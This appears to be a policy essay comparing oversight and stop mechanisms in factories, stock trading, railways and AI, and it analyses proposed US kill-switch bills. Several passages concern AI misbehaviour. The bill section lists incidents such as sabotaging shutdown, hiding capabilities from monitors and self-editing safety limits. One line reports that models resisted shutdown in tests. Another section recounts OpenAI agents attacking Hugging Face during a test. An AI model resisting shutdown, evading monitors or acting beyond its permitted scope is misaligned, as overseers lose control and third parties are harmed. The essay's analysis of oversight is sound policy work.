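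For *shorter shifts and rotation* to help, Mackworth's results suggest that each shift may need to be short. His participants did much worse after half an hour, but those who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest largely kept up their initial performance. Uber's limit of four hours in the driver's seat is eight times as long. Driving is more varied than watching a dial, so performance may decline more slowly on the road, but it could still decline within four hours.

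The mammography researchers' other suggestions include showing users how confident the AI is and making them feel accountable for their own decisions, according to RSNA, the radiologists' society that published their study. Their experiment didn't test these suggestions. The results from studies involving meals, luggage and animal X-rays also don't show how much any remedy would help someone supervising a car or a coding agent for months.

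### How to measure the catch rate of a given system

The most direct test is to plant errors, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest, and count the share that overseers stop while intervening can still help. Vasquez's turn of the steering wheel would count as a miss because it came too late. The planted errors should include both wrong advice and missing warnings, and the test should also count unnecessary interventions.

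The test also needs enough planted failures. If overseers catch 40 out of 50, the true catch rate could plausibly be from about 70% to 90%. Narrowing the margin to five percentage points either way takes about 250.

Planting test failures too often would inflate the measured detection rate, because people find common errors more easily. If real failures occur once in 1,000 cases, planting one more in every 1,000 would change reviewers' expectations little, but planting 250 at that rate would take 250,000 cases. A company with 100 reviewers who each handle 50 cases a day could get through that many in 50 working days. Repeating the test each year would show whether the reviewers were losing their skills.

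A company can't put a pedestrian in a car's path on a public road to test the operator. It can use a simulator or a closed course, as Uber did with motorised dummies when it trained its operators, but people who know they are being tested are likely to pay more attention. Camera footage from normal shifts is a useful check because it shows how often operators look away for longer than the time they would have to react, although it can't provide a catch rate. Uber already had this footage when Herzberg died, and the NTSB used it to time Vasquez's glances.

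## Does a kill switch stop the system?

Noticing a failure in time helps only if the kill switch then works. Factories and stock markets have had to install stopping devices for much longer than AI companies have, and their record shows how a device can satisfy the rule and still fail to stop the system.

### Bypassed guards in German factories

Many industrial machines have a guard door with a switch that halts the machine when the door opens. This protects workers even if nobody is paying attention. But a worker can run the machine with the door open by pushing a spare actuator (the part normally fixed to the door) into the switch.

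Germany's accident insurers suspected from their case files that bypassing protective devices was common, but had no reliable figures. Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006), in *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery*, surveyed people who knew metalworking plants. About two-thirds of the 940 respondents were inspectors or safety specialists. On average, respondents estimated that nearly 37% of protective devices were bypassed. Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth (2006), in *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines*, split this figure into 14% bypassed permanently and 23% temporarily.

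These figures are estimates. The companies' own safety specialists put the share lower, at just under a third, possibly because they know their machines better than a visiting inspector does, or because they don't want to look bad.

In the full results published by DGUV, the insurers' umbrella body, 43% of the reasons respondents gave concerned faster work, pressure to perform or higher output.

Inspectors also examined 202 actual cases of tampering. They had picked these machines because someone had tampered with them, so the cases can't show how common tampering is, but they do show how it happens:

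- In about three-quarters of the cases, bypassing the device took no great effort.
- More than half of the machines dated from 1995 or later, so old equipment wasn't the main explanation.
- Managers tolerated the bypass in almost 60% of cases, and about 14% of operators were explicitly expected to work that way.
- In 19 cases the manufacturer's own service staff had shown the customer how to do it.
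- Operators rated the danger at 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 6, while inspectors rated it at 4.2.

Some of the tampering was almost unavoidable. Of the machines on which workers had bypassed a protective device for automatic running or setup, 30% to 40% offered no safe way to do the job with the device working. For example, a worker who has to watch the tool while adjusting it can't do that through a closed steel door. But when workers bypassed a device for one particular task, more than two-thirds of the time they left it bypassed after the machine returned to automatic running, because nobody had a reason to restore it.

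Otto (2022), in *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen*, repeated the survey across all industries between 2019 and 2022. Safety specialists estimated that more than a quarter of machines had been tampered with. The earlier figure was a share of devices, and only in metalworking, so the difference between the two isn't evidence of an improvement. Over half of the respondents knew of at least one case that a superior had tolerated. Where managers tolerated tampering, it was more common and more accidents followed. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022) reports an estimate of about 10,000 injuries a year from tampering.

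This is hollowing out on a large scale. The law still requires the guard, and the guard is still on the machine.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was an American broker that sent customers' share orders to the stock exchanges by computer. On the morning of 1 August 2012, its order-routing system began buying and selling shares that no customer had asked for. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the events in an October 2013 order.

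Knight's system split each customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sent those to the market. Its servers still held some disused code. In the days before the failure, Knight installed new code that reused the signal once used to activate the old code. According to Feldman's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the servers, and no second technician checked. On that server, the signal activated the old code.

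The old code had once counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when the parent order was complete. Years earlier, Knight had moved this counter to another part of the system and never retested the old code, so it didn't notice that it had disabled the code's stopping mechanism. As a result, the server kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already filled.

While handling 212 small customer orders, Knight's system made more than four million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second. By the end, the firm had net purchases of about $3.5 billion in some stocks and net sales of about $3.15 billion in others. Unwinding these positions cost it more than $460 million. According to *Knight Capital Agrees to $12 Million Settlement for 2012 Errors* (2015), the firm's computers had produced dozens of error messages before these trades began, and nobody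 acted on them.

Knight's staff could have switched the system off at any time, but the SEC found that the firm had no procedures for halting the router when it behaved abnormally or for guiding staff during an incident. Its technicians tried to find the fault while the system kept trading. They removed the new code from the servers where it was working correctly, which activated the old code there too and made things worse.

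The harm a machine does before it stops is roughly

harm per minute × (minutes to notice + minutes to decide + minutes for the stop to take effect)

Knight lost about $10 million for each minute of trading. If the losses had built up evenly, halting the router after five minutes would have limited them to around $50 million. A faster switch would have made almost no difference, because Knight's staff spent nearly all the time noticing the problem and deciding what to do. Unlike a machine operator with an ISO 13850 emergency stop, Knight's technicians had to diagnose the fault and guess at the consequences of halting a broker's main system during trading hours before deciding.

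The case also counts against the argument that firms take enough care when they bear the whole loss. Knight had no halt procedure, although one would have cost very little. It bore the loss itself, which was much larger than the $12 million it paid to settle the SEC's charges, and by the following July it had combined with a rival, Getco.

### What trading rules now require

The SEC's 2010 market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, was meant to prevent such accidents and was already in force. It requires brokers to maintain controls on the orders they send to an exchange. According to Mondaq's summary, the controls must address erroneous orders, duplicate orders, and orders that exceed preset credit and capital limits. They block these orders automatically before they reach the market. Knight had some controls, but none compared the orders leaving the router with those going in, a check that would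 have revealed the fault within seconds.

The SEC's first enforcement action under Rule 15c3-5 was against Knight (SEC, 2013), and it came only after the failure the rule was supposed to prevent. *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a note to clients from the law firm WilmerHale, lists lessons for other brokers, including controls that halt a system when it behaves abnormally.

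Under the EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589, a firm that trades by algorithm must have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at every trading venue. The firm must also know which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order. Compliance staff must have access to the kill function or be in contact at all times with someone who does.

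Cancelling unexecuted orders wouldn't have helped Knight much, since its orders were being filled almost as fast as the router sent them. Other articles of the regulation address this by requiring firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without causing disorder in the market, and to have monitoring systems that raise an alert within five seconds of the relevant event. The alert requirement addresses the part of the formula that contributed most to Knight's loss, but a person must still read the alert and act on it.

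### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

No US federal law requires AI companies to be able to switch off their models. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) would change that. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026.

The bill covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at current US cloud prices. It covers a company that operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted or similar service, and earned at least $500 million from it, together with its affiliates, in the previous year. Personal, academic and non-commercial use is exempt.

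A test based on current prices becomes less strict as computing gets cheaper. If prices fall by 30%, a training run that cost $130 million last year costs $91 million this year, so an equally capable new model falls outside the definition. The Department of Homeland Security, which would enforce the law through its cybersecurity agency, could correct for this because it has to update the definitions every year.

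Companies covered by the law would have to keep the technical ability to do four things:

- stop the model from producing output ("inference")
- cut off users' access
- suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use that poses a risk
- shut the system down.

The department must also consider requiring graduated responses, including slowing the model down, disabling one of its capabilities, suspending it, and moving operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. The sponsors say the bill would establish this framework, but the text only requires the department to consider it.

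The emergency power comes into play once the department decides that a "covered incident" has taken place. It must first consult the Commerce Secretary and the head of national intelligence. There are four kinds of incident:

- someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- the system does something its developer or operator didn't intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
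- the system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- the system pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Only the second type of incident requires a minimum level of harm. Having no minimum for the others lets the government act before anyone gets hurt, but the fourth type is very broad. Its examples include a system that alters its safety restrictions without permission, so a coding agent that edits its own settings to finish a task could count. The company would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it.

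A company that receives an order must carry it out as soon as practicable, preserve the model and its records, notify users where it can, and confirm that it has complied. The department then checks compliance, by audit or inspection if necessary. The bill therefore makes the department responsible for verifying that the power is real, at least after an order. It doesn't require regular drills beforehand, like those the alerter rule requires for a locomotive's brakes.

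The company has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. If the department doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. For a company that earns $50 billion a year from its models, a mistaken week-long shutdown would cost about $960 million in revenue.

Fines run up to $2 million a day for breaking the law and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. For a company that takes in about $137 million a day, even the maximum fine could be cheaper than obeying. The maximum fine matches daily revenue only for a company with $7.3 billion in annual revenue. Few companies would decide on this arithmetic alone, because revenue isn't profit and the government could also ask a court to enforce the order, but a fixed fine deters less as the industry grows.

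### What falls outside the bill

The bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". This is sensible because testers deliberately provoke models into misbehaving, and having to report every success would discourage them from looking. But the most capable models are usually tested before they go on sale, so the exclusion applies when their developers know least about them.

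The bill also doesn't cover a company that uses a model only for its own work, because the company doesn't offer the model to others or earn revenue from it. It is less clear whether the bill covers an unreleased model at a company that sells other models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes the bill as covering only systems offered to third parties. But the bill defines a covered system only by the cost of the computing, so the department might argue that a company already covered for one model must be able to stop all of its large models.

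Published weights are the hardest gap to close. A model's weights are the numbers that determine its behaviour, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model. A developer that publishes them can shut down its own service, but not the downloaded copies. The bill mentions how a company releases its weights only as a factor for the department to consider when it updates the definitions. The bill could cover a cloud company that hosts a copy and earns $500 million from it, but not thousands of small users. An order to the developer wouldn't stop stolen copies either.

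In controlled tests, some advanced models have also interfered with attempts to shut them down, so a switch shouldn't depend on the model's cooperation.

### Supporters, critics and the bill's prospects

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents supporters' argument that nothing currently requires developers to be able to intervene when a model misbehaves. It cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters favoured a guaranteed ability to shut systems down. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compares the switch to brakes, which let cars go fast, and expects companies that can stop their agents to win customers from those that can't.

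If Beall is right, the companies have a commercial reason to build the switch anyway, and for a model on their own servers it can't be very hard. The bill's main addition would then be the government's power to order its use, which is also what worries critics most.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes the opponents' case in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). He thinks it very unlikely that the government could use the shutdown power quickly enough to deal with a cyberattack. He also expects companies to meet the legal minimum and stop competing on safety, which would create a false baseline. He fears the law would put American developers at a disadvantage because it wouldn't bind Chinese ones. He considers a government kill switch for any communications technology extraordinarily dangerous if abused. Congress abandoned a proposed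 "internet kill switch" in 2010 partly over similar concerns about speech.

The objection about speed is strong where harm happens in minutes. A department that must first determine that an incident has occurred and consult two other officials would not have stopped Knight's router in time. An order could still prevent a second incident, or overrule a company that refuses to stop. The worry about abuse deserves more attention than the sponsors give it, because the bill sets no expiry date for an order.

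Reason also reports a concern that the bill is a knee-jerk reaction to a single incident, the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. This seems wrong, because the draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack.

As of 26 November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wanted it passed in the "lame duck" session, before the new Congress takes over on 3 January. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), published on 4 December, describes a kill switch as one of several proposals, with no clear consensus on which could make it into a final law. Lieu will be in a better position next year, when his party controls the House and he chairs its caucus. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell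 & Moring expects him to keep pushing the bill but warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

### An earlier bill and a rival one

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that also applied to models costing more than $100 million to train. Before training began, a developer had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of the training run, the model and any modified versions under its control. This went further than H.R. 9917, whose list of required abilities doesn't mention training. The requirement did not cover copies outside the developer's control, and no realistic rule could.

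Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. The same objection applies to H.R. 9917.

The main federal rival to Lieu's bill is the FRONTIER Act, from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It covers much more than shutdowns, including audits and incident reports. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) describes emergency orders that differ from Lieu's on almost every point:

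| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce |
| Trigger | An incident has occurred | A present or impending catastrophic risk |
| Development and internal use | Not mentioned | Covered |
| Length of an order | No limit stated | 45 days (provisional) or 90 days (final, renewable on a fresh finding) |
| Challenge | Company petitions, and silence means refusal | Hearing at which the government must justify the order |
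| Maximum fine for defying it | $20 million a day | $10 million per violation per day, with criminal liability if wilful |

The FRONTIER Act's power starts earlier and reaches further into the company, but it lapses unless the government renews its case. That looks like the better design, because an official who can stop a model on the basis of a forecast needs tighter limits than one who must wait for an incident. The Act's weak point is its threshold for catastrophe. Before any such harm has occurred, the government would have to show that at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage, is foreseeable.

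### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the government shut down a frontier model without using either law. According to Lieu's office, the Department of Commerce used an export law against two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of their hacking capabilities. The office calls this method awkward. PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* dates the action to 12 June.

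The episode is good evidence that a government can stop a commercial model when the company complies and runs the model on servers it controls, but weak evidence about harder cases, such as a company that resists or a model whose weights are public.

Lieu and Moran cite the suspension as a reason for their bill, but its emergency power might not have applied in that case. The power requires that an incident has occurred, and the sponsors' complaint was about what the models were capable of. The bill also requires companies to be able to suspend accounts or patterns of use that pose a risk, but that is narrower than withdrawing a whole model. The FRONTIER Act fits the case better because it deals with risks that haven't yet materialised. It would also become the federal government's only means of restricting a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, so export law could not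 be used for that purpose again.

### Nine days at Hugging Face

The other event the sponsors cite raises a different problem. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during an internal test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) covers the timeline:

- 11 to 13 July: the attack takes place.
- 16 July: Hugging Face discloses that someone has broken in.
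- 20 July: OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them.

OpenAI made this public on 21 July. It ran the agents on systems it controlled and could have stopped them at any point during the attack, but it didn't know there was anything to stop. It only understood what had happened a week after the attack ended, when even a perfect kill switch would have been too late.

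Hugging Face had evidence of the attack before OpenAI did, but could only defend its own systems. OpenAI could halt the agents but hadn't connected them to the break-in. A rule that only requires a kill switch does nothing to get such evidence to the company that can halt the agents. The EU's trading rules go further by requiring a firm to know which algorithm sent each order and to generate alerts within seconds. An equivalent for AI agents might require companies to log every action an agent takes outside its test environment, raise an alarm when it contacts a system it shouldn't, and give outsiders a number to call.

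H.R. 9917 does not require companies to detect incidents quickly. The 15-day reporting period starts when the company becomes aware of an incident, so OpenAI would have had until 4 August to report this one. A company that monitors its agents badly would have a later deadline.

The bill might not have applied. Broadband Breakfast points out that the attack began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI hadn't released. But the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents arguably left when they broke into another company's systems, and PYMNTS reports that they used GPT-5.6 Sol as well as the more capable unreleased model. A court might accept these arguments, but the bill's sponsors say it addresses this incident, so its text should clearly cover the incident without relying on them.

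### When other people depend on the system

Shutting down a model may be too costly even when the kill switch works. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) notes that the bill worries businesses that rely on frontier models and would have to keep operating if the government shut one down.

Suppose there are signs that a model may be about to cause $10 billion of damage, and investigating them will take 24 hours. Shutting the model down for that day is worthwhile if

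probability of the damage × size of the damage > cost of the shutdown

If customers lose $1 million an hour without the model, a 24-hour shutdown costs $24 million, and a 0.24% probability of harm is enough to justify it. Suppose that a few years later, banks, hospitals and delivery companies have built the same model into their work and would lose $20 million an hour. The shutdown now costs $480 million, so the probability has to reach 4.8%. The switch and the danger are the same, but harm must be twenty times as likely to justify using the switch.

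Gathering stronger evidence takes time, which increases the middle term of the formula for harm. It also makes a false alarm more expensive, so an official who has ordered one mistaken shutdown will probably wait longer next time. A shutdown could also cause physical harm. If a hospital uses the model to schedule surgery, switching it off may not put it in the safe state that the EU's AI Act requires.

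Fallbacks lower the cost of a shutdown. H.R. 9917 directs the department to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and whether to require companies to be able to move operations to a backup or an earlier version. If a backup cut customers' losses from $20 million to $2 million an hour, the necessary probability would fall from 4.8% to about 0.5%. An earlier version helps only if it doesn't share the fault, and a rival's model helps only if the rival has enough spare computing power to serve all the displaced customers at once.

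Backups also cost money every day but are useful only when someone presses the switch. A hospital that keeps staff who can schedule surgery by hand pays for a skill it almost never needs, and a competitor that stops keeping such staff will have lower costs. A rule that requires AI companies to keep a switch doesn't require their customers to keep those staff.

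## Do staffing and inspection rules survive cost pressure? The railways

American railways have long faced both staffing rules and pressure to cut crews. Train crews shrank from about five people in the 1960s to two by the 1990s, according to the Eleventh Circuit's ruling on the two-person crew rule. New technology made the smaller crews possible, and no federal rule set a minimum crew size until 2024.

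Each cut saved roughly one wage per train, but going from two people to one would carry a different risk. In a crew of four, three people might notice the fourth's mistake, while an engineer working alone has nobody else to notice one. The safe operation of trains with two people is therefore weak evidence that trains with one would be safe.

The largest railways (Class I) still put at least two people on every main-line train, probably because of union contracts more than federal law. Some of the regional railways (Class II) and the 600 or so short lines (Class III) already run trains with one person.

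### Lac-Mégantic and Casselton

In July 2013 an engineer working alone parked a train of crude oil on a slope in Quebec and left it unattended overnight. A locomotive caught fire, and firefighters shut its engine down. The air brakes then slowly lost pressure, and the engineer hadn't set enough hand brakes to hold the train. It rolled downhill into the town of Lac-Mégantic, where it derailed and exploded, killing 47 people.

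Canadian rules didn't require a second person on the train. Within weeks of the derailment, the government ordered railways to use at least two people on trains carrying dangerous goods. But Canada's accident investigators could not conclude that the one-person crew had contributed to the accident, according to the dissent in the Eleventh Circuit case. The US regulator, the Federal Railroad Administration, later attributed the derailment to the engineer's failure to follow the rules rather than to the lack of a second crew member.

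That distinction is weaker than it sounds, because one of the main jobs of a second person is to catch a colleague's failure to follow a rule. A conductor might have set more hand brakes or questioned whether there were enough, or might have made the same misjudgement and left for the night too. The investigators' finding is consistent with either possibility.

The second accident happened that December at Casselton, North Dakota, where a crude-oil train hit a derailed grain train. The regulator credited a crew with "heroic actions" that kept the fire from getting further out of control, and argued that one person couldn't have done as much. In 2019 it argued instead that one person with a well-planned accident protocol could have managed the same response.

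One of the trains at Casselton had two people aboard and the other had three, so the case can't show that larger crews prevent collisions. At most, it shows that they help afterwards. Whether that help justifies paying a second person on every train depends on how often it is needed and whether local emergency services could provide it instead.

### From proposal to rule, 2016 to 2024

A month after Lac-Mégantic, the regulator asked an advisory committee to study crew size. The committee's working group had not agreed on any recommendation by its April 2014 deadline. In March 2016 the regulator proposed a two-person minimum anyway, while admitting that it had no "reliable or conclusive statistical data" on whether one-person crews were more or less safe.

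It withdrew the proposal in May 2019, citing the same lack of data. The administrator at the time, Ron Batory, relied on a study by the consulting firm Oliver Wyman, which had found no concrete evidence that two-person crews were safer. The study was commissioned by the Association of American Railroads (AAR), the large railways' trade group, according to FreightWaves' *Federal court upholds challenge to FRA’s two-person rail crew rule*, whose headline gets the court's decision backwards. The regulator also announced that its withdrawal would override any state law requiring a minimum crew size.

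The Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, annulled the withdrawal in 2021. It held that by overriding the states, the regulator had in effect created a national one-person rule without first proposing it or justifying it on safety or economic grounds. The ruling reopened the question of crew size but didn't require two-person crews.

The regulator made a new proposal in July 2022 and received about 13,500 comments, more than 98.5% of them in favour. It issued the final rule in April 2024, which took effect on 10 June. The number of comments reflects how strongly rail workers and their supporters felt but isn't evidence about accidents.

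The regulator proposed the rule under President Obama, withdrew it under Trump and revived it under Biden, relying largely on the same six research reports each time. The reports covered how engineers and conductors share mental work, how tired they get, and how new technology affects their jobs, but none measured whether one-person trains have more accidents. With so little direct evidence, the outcome depended heavily on which side officials expected to prove its case.

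### How the crew rule works

The rule requires two people per train by default. It doesn't cover some tourist and passenger trains, trains an operator runs by remote control, or certain loading and unloading operations. Other freight railways have two ways to qualify for using one person.

The *notice* route is open to small (Class II and III) railways. They can continue a one-person operation, even with hazardous materials, if they had already run it for at least two years when the rule took effect. They can also start a new one if it carries no hazardous materials. In both cases, the railway must notify the regulator, adopt rules on radio communication and accident response, and fit an alerter in the controlling locomotive.

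The *special approval* route is for Class I railways, and for smaller ones that want to start carrying hazardous materials with a one-person crew. The railway submits information on 15 topics and a risk assessment that identifies each hazard and explains how the railway will reduce it. The public has 60 days to comment, and the regulator normally decides within 120 days of receiving the petition. It approves the operation only if it would be "as safe or safer" than one with a two-person crew. The railway must then report its safety data every year.

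The regulator made four substantial changes between the 2022 proposal and the final rule:

- It dropped a complete ban on carrying hazardous materials with one person.
- It let small railways start new one-person operations by notice if they carry no hazardous materials.
- It gave existing one-person operations two years to fit alerters.
- It replaced the test for special approval, "consistent with railroad safety", with "as safe or safer" than two people.

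The first three changes loosened the rule, while the fourth set a clearer and probably higher standard for railways. The first is the most surprising, because the rule began as a response to Lac-Mégantic. A regional railway that had carried crude oil with one person aboard for two years could continue without approval. The railway would need an alerter, but an alerter can't help when a train rolls away with nobody aboard. The regulator argued that these railways had a safety record to judge by and promised to monitor them closely. But two years on a small railway is a short record for judging the risk of an accident as rare as Lac-Mégantic.

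### The ruling of August 2026

Six railways and two trade groups challenged the rule, and the Eleventh Circuit upheld it by two votes to one on 11 August 2026. The main arguments were about data and labour costs.

On data, the railways argued that the law lets the regulator issue safety rules only "as necessary", and that nobody had shown this one to be necessary. The majority read the phrase as giving the regulator discretion over when to act. It quoted an earlier judgment that an agency "need not suffer the flood before building the levee". It also accepted the reasons the regulator had given:

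- Some freight trains are now nearly three miles long, which makes them harder to operate.
- The rate of accidents due to human error rose by more than 40% between 2013 and 2022.
- Positive train control, the automatic braking system, sometimes fails and doesn't perform eight of the conductor's safety functions.
- Crews described accidents that a second person had prevented. In one case a child on the track didn't react to the horn or bell, and the conductor ran out onto the nose of the engine to warn the child.

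Judge Elizabeth Branch, dissenting, found no link between these trends and crew size. The figures on train length came from a 2019 study of the years up to 2017, so they couldn't show what had changed since the withdrawal, and the concern about technology was based on a 2009 report. The regulator hadn't named any accident that it attributed to having a one-person crew instead of a two-person crew.

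Her criticism of the accident figures could go further. Both sides agreed that Class I railways run all their main-line trains with at least two people, so much of the rise in human error must have happened on trains that already had a second person. The rise is hardly evidence that a second person protects against error, though it could mean that railways need more protection.

The majority reasonably replied that insisting on statistical proof would mean waiting for many one-person trains to crash. It also noted that the railways had produced no evidence that crew size makes no difference. The data are poor partly because the regulator's accident form doesn't record how many people were in the controlling cab. In 2016, the National Transportation Safety Board asked the regulator to add this.

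The rule could help provide the missing evidence, since railways with special approval must report their results. But a large railway must show that one person is as safe as two before it can run the one-person trains that would provide the best evidence. The railways called this standard "virtually impossible to satisfy". The majority dismissed that claim as speculation, which is fair until the regulator has decided some applications. A small trial on a simple route, with extra safeguards, would be a sensible first application.

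### What the second person costs

The regulator estimated that the rule would cost $6.6 million over ten years, mostly for paperwork and alerters. Its highest estimate for the 2016 proposal had been $27.7 million. The railways said the estimate had fallen mainly because the regulator now left out the cost of labour.

The majority checked this and found that labour accounted for only $2.01 million of the earlier estimate, after exemptions. That is less than a tenth of the $21.1 million difference, so the railways were wrong about the cause.

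But the $2.01 million is low. At a 7% discount rate, it would pay for about three full-time workers at the $50 an hour used in the earlier break-even calculation. The 2016 estimate must have been based on the assumption that the rule would stop very few trains from switching to one-person crews. If the large railways could do without 1,000 conductors at that wage, they would save about $100 million a year.

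The regulator argued, and the majority agreed, that railways can avoid this cost by getting special approval. Branch replied that a railway has to keep paying the second person while it waits for approval, and indefinitely if the regulator refuses. She pointed out that the regulator's lawyer had told the court the agency expected two-person crews to remain the general rule. Her dissent seems right about the economics, even if the majority was right that the law doesn't require a cost-benefit analysis. A rule can't both keep a second person on most trains and cost the railways almost nothing, unless they would have kept that person anyway.

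The court only had to decide whether the regulator had acted reasonably within its powers, so the ruling doesn't settle whether the rule is good policy. In September, railway groups asked the full Eleventh Circuit to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *Rail Industry Wants Full 11th Circ. To Review FRA Rule*). A future administration could also propose to repeal the rule.

### The request for fewer track inspections

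Railways can cut track inspectors as well as train crew. American rules on track inspection date from 1971, according to an Associated Press report in The Gazette. They generally require an inspector to look at main-line track twice a week. Slow, lightly used lines without passenger trains need only one inspection a week.

Railways can also measure track by machine. Lasers and other sensors on a train record the track's geometry, including the distance between the rails, their relative heights, and how straight they run. Unstaffed measuring equipment can ride in an ordinary freight train, so it measures the track under load without closing the line.

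The regulator let every Class I railway test combinations of machine and visual inspection from 2018, and gave BNSF a waiver to use them more widely in 2021. It refused Norfolk Southern a similar waiver in 2022 and then ended the remaining tests. A working group met 11 times to review the results but couldn't agree on a new rule. FreightWaves' *Feds OK automation, say railroads can make fewer visual track safety checks* reports that the regulator's previous administrator, Amit Bose, turned down several requests to expand the programmes. Under Bose, the regulator eventually proposed a rule to ensure that automated inspection wouldn't eliminate jobs.

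In April 2025 the AAR asked for a waiver that would cut visual inspections from twice a week to twice a month, or from 104 a year to 24. On 5 December the Federal Railroad Administration (2025) granted part of the request:

| | The railways asked for | The regulator allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Visual inspection | Twice a month | Once a week |
| Machine measurement | Once a month | Once a month |
| Time to deal with a severe geometry defect | 48 hours | Immediately on notification |
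| Time to deal with any other geometry defect | 72 hours | 24 hours |
| Return to full visual inspection | After two months in a row above the defect limits | The next inspection week |

The waiver lasts five years and is open to any railway that accepts its conditions, including commuter lines. Under earlier waivers, the oldest from 1974, some commuter railways have inspected once a week and run a geometry test every three months.

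### The limit of 2.0 defects per 100 miles

Each class of American track has a maximum speed. Freight trains may run at up to 60 mph on Class 4 track, 40 mph on Class 3 and 25 mph on Class 2. Under the waiver, track has a geometry defect when it no longer meets the standard for its class, so trains would have to slow to the limit of a lower class. The defect is severe if the track would drop two or more classes, for instance from 60 mph to 25 mph.

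A railway may have at most 2.0 geometry defects and 0.1 severe defects per 100 miles tested. If it exceeds either limit, it must return to two visual inspections a week from the start of the next inspection week until it meets both limits again. This requirement applies even if there has been no accident and no official has ordered the change.

This is a much better design than a waiver that simply expires after five years. It gives the railway a financial reason to maintain its track, because poor maintenance brings back the cost of the extra inspections. The condition takes effect within days, rather than the two months the railways proposed. The regulator can also pause a railway's waiver after a derailment, or if its inspectors' findings differ from the railway's.

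One weakness is that railways choose how to group their lines when they calculate average defect rates. Suppose a railway finds ten defects on 900 miles of good track and eight on 100 miles of bad track. The bad track has four times the permitted rate of two defects per 100 miles. But if the railway groups all 1,000 miles together, the average is 1.8 per 100 miles, and the railway can reduce inspections everywhere.

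The limit for severe defects strengthens the incentive to form large groups. A single severe defect ends the reduction for a group of 500 miles, because it puts the rate at 0.2 per 100 miles, but a group of 1,000 miles can have one and still meet the limit. The regulator asks railways to group lines with similar traffic and operation in mind, and lets them change the groups only once a year. It could also close the gap by setting a limit for each line.

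A railway could also lower its score without repairing anything. Track that is defective at 60 mph may be acceptable at 40 mph, so setting a temporary speed limit just before the test would remove the defect from the count. The regulator anticipated this and forbids railways to lift such a limit until they have done the repair.

The larger problem is that the limits apply only to geometry defects. If its inspectors come half as often, a railway could miss more cracked or missing parts without triggering the automatic return, because the machine doesn't count those defects. The monthly reports must list defects that inspectors find, so the regulator may notice a change, but no threshold requires it to act.

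A railway also needs enough inspectors to go back to inspecting twice a week. If it has dismissed half of them, it can't do so on the following Sunday. The waiver doesn't require it to keep a minimum number. The rule that Bose's agency proposed might have helped with this, whatever its drawbacks.

### What a machine measures and what an inspector sees

The main opponent of the waiver is the track workers' union, the Brotherhood of Maintenance of Way Employes Division (BMWED). According to the Altoona Mirror's *Norfolk Southern* (2026), the union claims that automated inspection can detect only 26% of track defects and that people are needed to find the rest. Its president, Tony Cardwell, calls the technology "a glorified tape measure" in Railway Supply's *automated railroad track inspections reshape safety rules*. Critics of the waiver also say that inspectors notice combinations of small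 faults that could derail a train even when each measurement is within range.

The union has jobs at stake, and its 26% figure doesn't measure how dangerous the defects are. If a machine finds a quarter of all defects, those could be the ones behind half of all derailments, or only a tenth. A machine can detect some other faults only after they change the track's geometry, as when rotten ties let the rails spread apart, and by then the track is already less safe.

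The railways' figures have a different weakness. An AAR spokesman says in FreightWaves' *FRA Greenlights Expanded Rail Track Tech Tests* that automated inspection has "in some cases" reduced geometry defects by 90%. Geometry defects should fall when railways measure geometry more often and repair what the machine finds, but the figure doesn't measure the defects that only a person would have found. Several railways in the test programmes never cut visual inspections below the legal minimum, so their results can't show that fewer inspections are safe.

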